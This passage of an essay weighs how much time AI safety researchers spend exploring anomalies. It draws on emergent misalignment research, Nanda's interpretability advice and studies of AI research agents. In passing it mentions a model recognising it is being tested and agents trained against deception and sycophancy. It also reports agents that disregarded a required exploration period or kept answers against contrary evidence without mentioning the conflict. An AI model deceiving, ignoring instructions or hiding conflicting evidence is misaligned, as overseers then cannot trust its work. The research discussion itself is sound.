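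This rule also determines how much slack she needs. If three anomalies a week pass the test, she needs six hours, so her 40-hour week becomes 26 hours of aimed work, 6 of slack and 8 of exploration. If she has only two hours to spare, she should check the anomaly with the highest expected value per hour.

The weak point is the estimate of the chance that an anomaly will lead to a discovery, since hardly anyone can tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance by looking at the anomaly. Experience corrects the estimate slowly. A researcher who checks 50 anomalies, each with a 2% chance, still has a 36% chance of discovering nothing, and will then probably conclude that she is checking the wrong anomalies.

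It is easier to reduce the time a check takes, for example by repeating the run or asking the original model the same question. Betley's question to the insecure-code model took perhaps a minute. If a discovery is worth 300 hours, a one-minute question is worth asking when it has at least a 1 in 18,000 chance of leading to one. The rule therefore amounts to always running checks this short.

### Rules that researchers use

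Researchers can't calculate a and b, so they use rules of thumb. The most explicit ones come from Neel Nanda's team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper advises researchers who explore to set a time limit in advance. The team aims for good evidence within two weeks on whether a direction is working. Every few days, researchers should step back and ask what they have found and whether they are in a rabbit hole. At the end, they should look for a proxy task that their insight helps with, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one and want to continue, they may extend the work once, again with a time limit.

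Researchers can choose a proxy task after they have an insight. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a model trained to reason step by step with its version from before that training. The models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The earlier model could also reconsider if someone supplied the "Wait", but it was bad at judging when to do so. The researchers then built a hybrid in which the earlier model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which gave them a test of an idea they had reached through exploration.

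Elsewhere in the post, the team answers the objection that strict limits sacrifice breakthroughs. It says readers can treat the two weeks as a check-in and continue if they have ideas or see progress, as long as they do so deliberately. It also accepts longer periods for work with slow feedback, such as designing new kinds of network. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda says a limit is needed because most directions aren't fruitful, so a researcher needs something that makes her "fail fast".

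The team advises newer researchers to work with a tentative proxy task, and it did the same when it searched the transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. Its two tasks were to find strange behaviour and to find signs that the model recognised tests. It found some of both, including a passage in which the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". The team says the work was much less productive before it had a goal in mind.

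Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides a project into stages instead of hours:

- Ideation: choose a problem, or take one from a mentor.
- Exploration: gain information quickly, and keep asking whether you are learning enough for the time you spend.
- Understanding: test specific hypotheses, and ask whether what you learn is relevant.
- Distillation: reduce the findings to a few claims, and write them up with evidence that would convince a sceptic.

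All three budgets can appear in one project of this kind. Exploration has its own stage, and slack belongs mostly to the understanding stage, where Nanda expects researchers to go back to exploring when they get anomalous results. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they wrongly believe they should have a hypothesis while they are still exploring. The later advice about tentative proxy tasks gives them a provisional goal sooner.

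### Would these rules have allowed emergent misalignment?

The two-week limit applies to exploration, so it wouldn't have ended the three months of extra experiments by Betley's group, which had a definite question. Once the insecure-code model had given a clearly misaligned answer, the group also had an obvious proxy task, counting how often this happened.

The project was at greater risk earlier, after the insecure-code experiment had failed once. A researcher who wanted to fail fast might have dropped it then, although the failure came from OpenAI's file check and wasn't evidence against the idea. A new two-week limit would probably have given Betley enough time to clean the file and train the model.

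A stricter rule about finishing would have done more damage. If the group had limited itself to two weeks of strengthening its finished paper, it would have published without the experiment, because Betley spent the first month on other work. Nanda's team has no such rule, but its advice to put effort where it helps most with advanced AI could easily lead someone to drop a finished paper for the next project.

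The team's advice on where to explore also fits poorly with both famous cases. It recommends settings that resemble future AI systems and leaves out toy models, very small language models, and models deliberately trained to have a fault, because their quirks may not generalise. Grokking appeared in a toy model, and emergent misalignment appeared in a model trained to write insecure code. But the team accepts such projects if they have a convincing goal and proxy task. Betley's group could probably have met that standard, but the grokking researchers had no safety goal.

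Whether the rules would have allowed Lu's project is a close call. They allow two weeks of exploration and an extension of the same length, so a month would have been acceptable but two months would not. In any case, Nanda's team makes an exception for Lindsey's group.

Checking the rules against successes shows only which successes they might have prevented. Their benefit is the months that researchers didn't spend on unproductive tangents, and nobody has a list of those.

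### Experience, the field and the deadline

Experience mainly changes b, the productivity of exploration. Nanda thinks exploration should eventually feel like play, but only once a researcher has well-calibrated intuitions, which take time to develop. Part of what he calls research taste is knowing which anomalies to investigate. Under the first model, a beginner who is four times as productive at aimed work as at exploration should explore for about 2.4 hours a week, and an expert who is equally good at both should explore for 20. But the model leaves out what the beginner learns by exploring. Quick checks like the one that exposed the glitch tokens need little taste, so a beginner has good reason to keep her slack even if she does little open-ended exploration.

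A field can take risks that one person can't. Fifty checks that find nothing could be a serious problem for a researcher whose contract is ending. But if ten researchers each check 50 anomalies, with a 2% chance of success per check, at least one researcher will almost certainly succeed. The field therefore benefits from more long shots than its members are comfortable taking, unless their employers tolerate long stretches without results.

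Individual researchers also don't have to divide their time the way the field does. If a ratio of 2 applied to the roughly 600 full-time researchers in technical AI safety, the best division would be 480 on aimed work and 120 on exploration. All 600 could spend a fifth of their time exploring, or 120 people with a gift for it could explore full-time. The next researcher should do aimed work if 200 people are already exploring, and explore if only 50 are. Nanda's team and Richard Ngo could agree about the value of each kind of work and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about how many people are exploring now.

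The expected time to advanced AI matters because a finding that arrives too late is worth little. Nanda's team particularly values work that becomes useful in two to five years. If half the value of exploration would arrive too late, b halves, a/b goes from 2 to 4, and the best amount of exploration falls from 8 hours a week to 2.4. But a short deadline also reduces the value of long focused projects, so a might fall too.

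The deadline is a much stronger argument against slow programmes, such as the search for a deep theory of intelligence that Ngo favours, than against a quick experiment with a new model. Researchers at Imperial College London, for example, had extended the work on emergent misalignment four months after the paper came out.

### Can AI agents do the exploring?

AI research agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and run experiments with little supervision, make exploratory runs cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of running their agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. At those rates, a two-hour check costs $8 instead of $300, and the break-even chance in the second model falls from 1 in 150 to about 1 in 5,600. Having a person spend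 ten minutes reading the result raises the cost to $33 and the break-even chance to about 1 in 1,400. Human reading time would then be the main expense, unless the agents can pick out the interesting results themselves.

The agents in that study, which two of the researchers carried out at Anthropic, did focused research. The study covered ten alignment failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, each measured by several benchmarks. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. They repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never been shown. Experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on these the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4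 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't refine their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

The agents did this without exploring widely. The variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly while the scores rose, and for one failure 98% of their methods took the same basic approach. Starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help. Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that a judge rated as novel. On a broader behavioural audit, the novel method did much better for one failure and worse for another.

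These results support focused work on problems that already have a score. They can't show whether exploration finds new problems, because the agents weren't looking for any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark. Emergent misalignment had no benchmark before Betley's group found it. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. People could then find the failures and leave much of the search for remedies to agents.

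Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested less structured work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors firmly rejected both resulting papers.

Earlier trials had shown that the agents explored too little, so the team told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had done enough. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never started again from a different idea, although automated reviewers kept rejecting their drafts. Both finished with more than half the money unspent. When the team repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6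 Sol, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

Nanda limits exploration to two weeks because people explore for too long. These agents needed a minimum exploration time, and they ignored the one they had. Still, one agent found that fine-tuning a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it broadly misaligned, a result about emergent misalignment that its reviewers found interesting. The study covers only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards safe negative results.

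Other tests suggest that agents often notice an anomaly and then do nothing about it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes giving agents biological data in three versions: intact, with the evidence for the expected answer removed, and with that evidence reversed. When the evidence was removed, the agents often noticed, but those based on Claude still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. When it was reversed, the agents often gave the same answer. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but in most of the runs where the answer stayed the same, the agent never mentioned a conflict.

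*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent proposing a molecular structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms. The measurement showed three, and the agent noted the discrepancy but kept its answer. Human researchers also dismiss anomalies, as Scott's supervisor did with the pancreas, but an agent that has written the discrepancy down has already done the part that people usually find hard.

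Agents may get worse at noticing false results during long projects. *InquiTree* (2026) planted false results in agents' investigations and also showed the same results to the models in isolation. The models were only weakly able to spot the false results in isolation, and they seemed to use even less of that ability during an investigation. The researchers suspect that a long record encourages an agent to keep its account consistent. If so, a fresh agent that sees only the data might detect anomalies better than the agent that ran the experiment.

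Agents also do better when someone narrows the question. In *Position* (2026), agents had to find a way to tell particles apart by the timing of their signals. None of the five agents given a fully open task found a method that worked across the tested conditions. The only three successes outside the control group came from agents whose instructions named candidate measures.

Cheap runs could still produce lucky findings if there are enough of them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects surprising results from AI systems and suggests that happy accidents might become common as AI spreads through the sciences, though most of the results it collects were problems that researchers had to fix. But the runs will be less varied if they all come from similar models. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that training models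 on human preferences pushes their output towards consensus.

Relying on agents to notice unexpected results is also risky. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents detect. An agent assigned only to lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment would have had no reason to question a score of 0%.

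For now, this favours giving agents many of the runs and keeping people's slack for reading the results and deciding what to follow up. It may also favour more human exploration. If agents take over the aimed work that has a clear score, an extra human hour on that work is worth less. If a/b then falls from 2 to 1, the best amount of human exploration rises from 8 hours a week to 20. That argument depends on agents remaining poor at open-ended work, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with stronger models.
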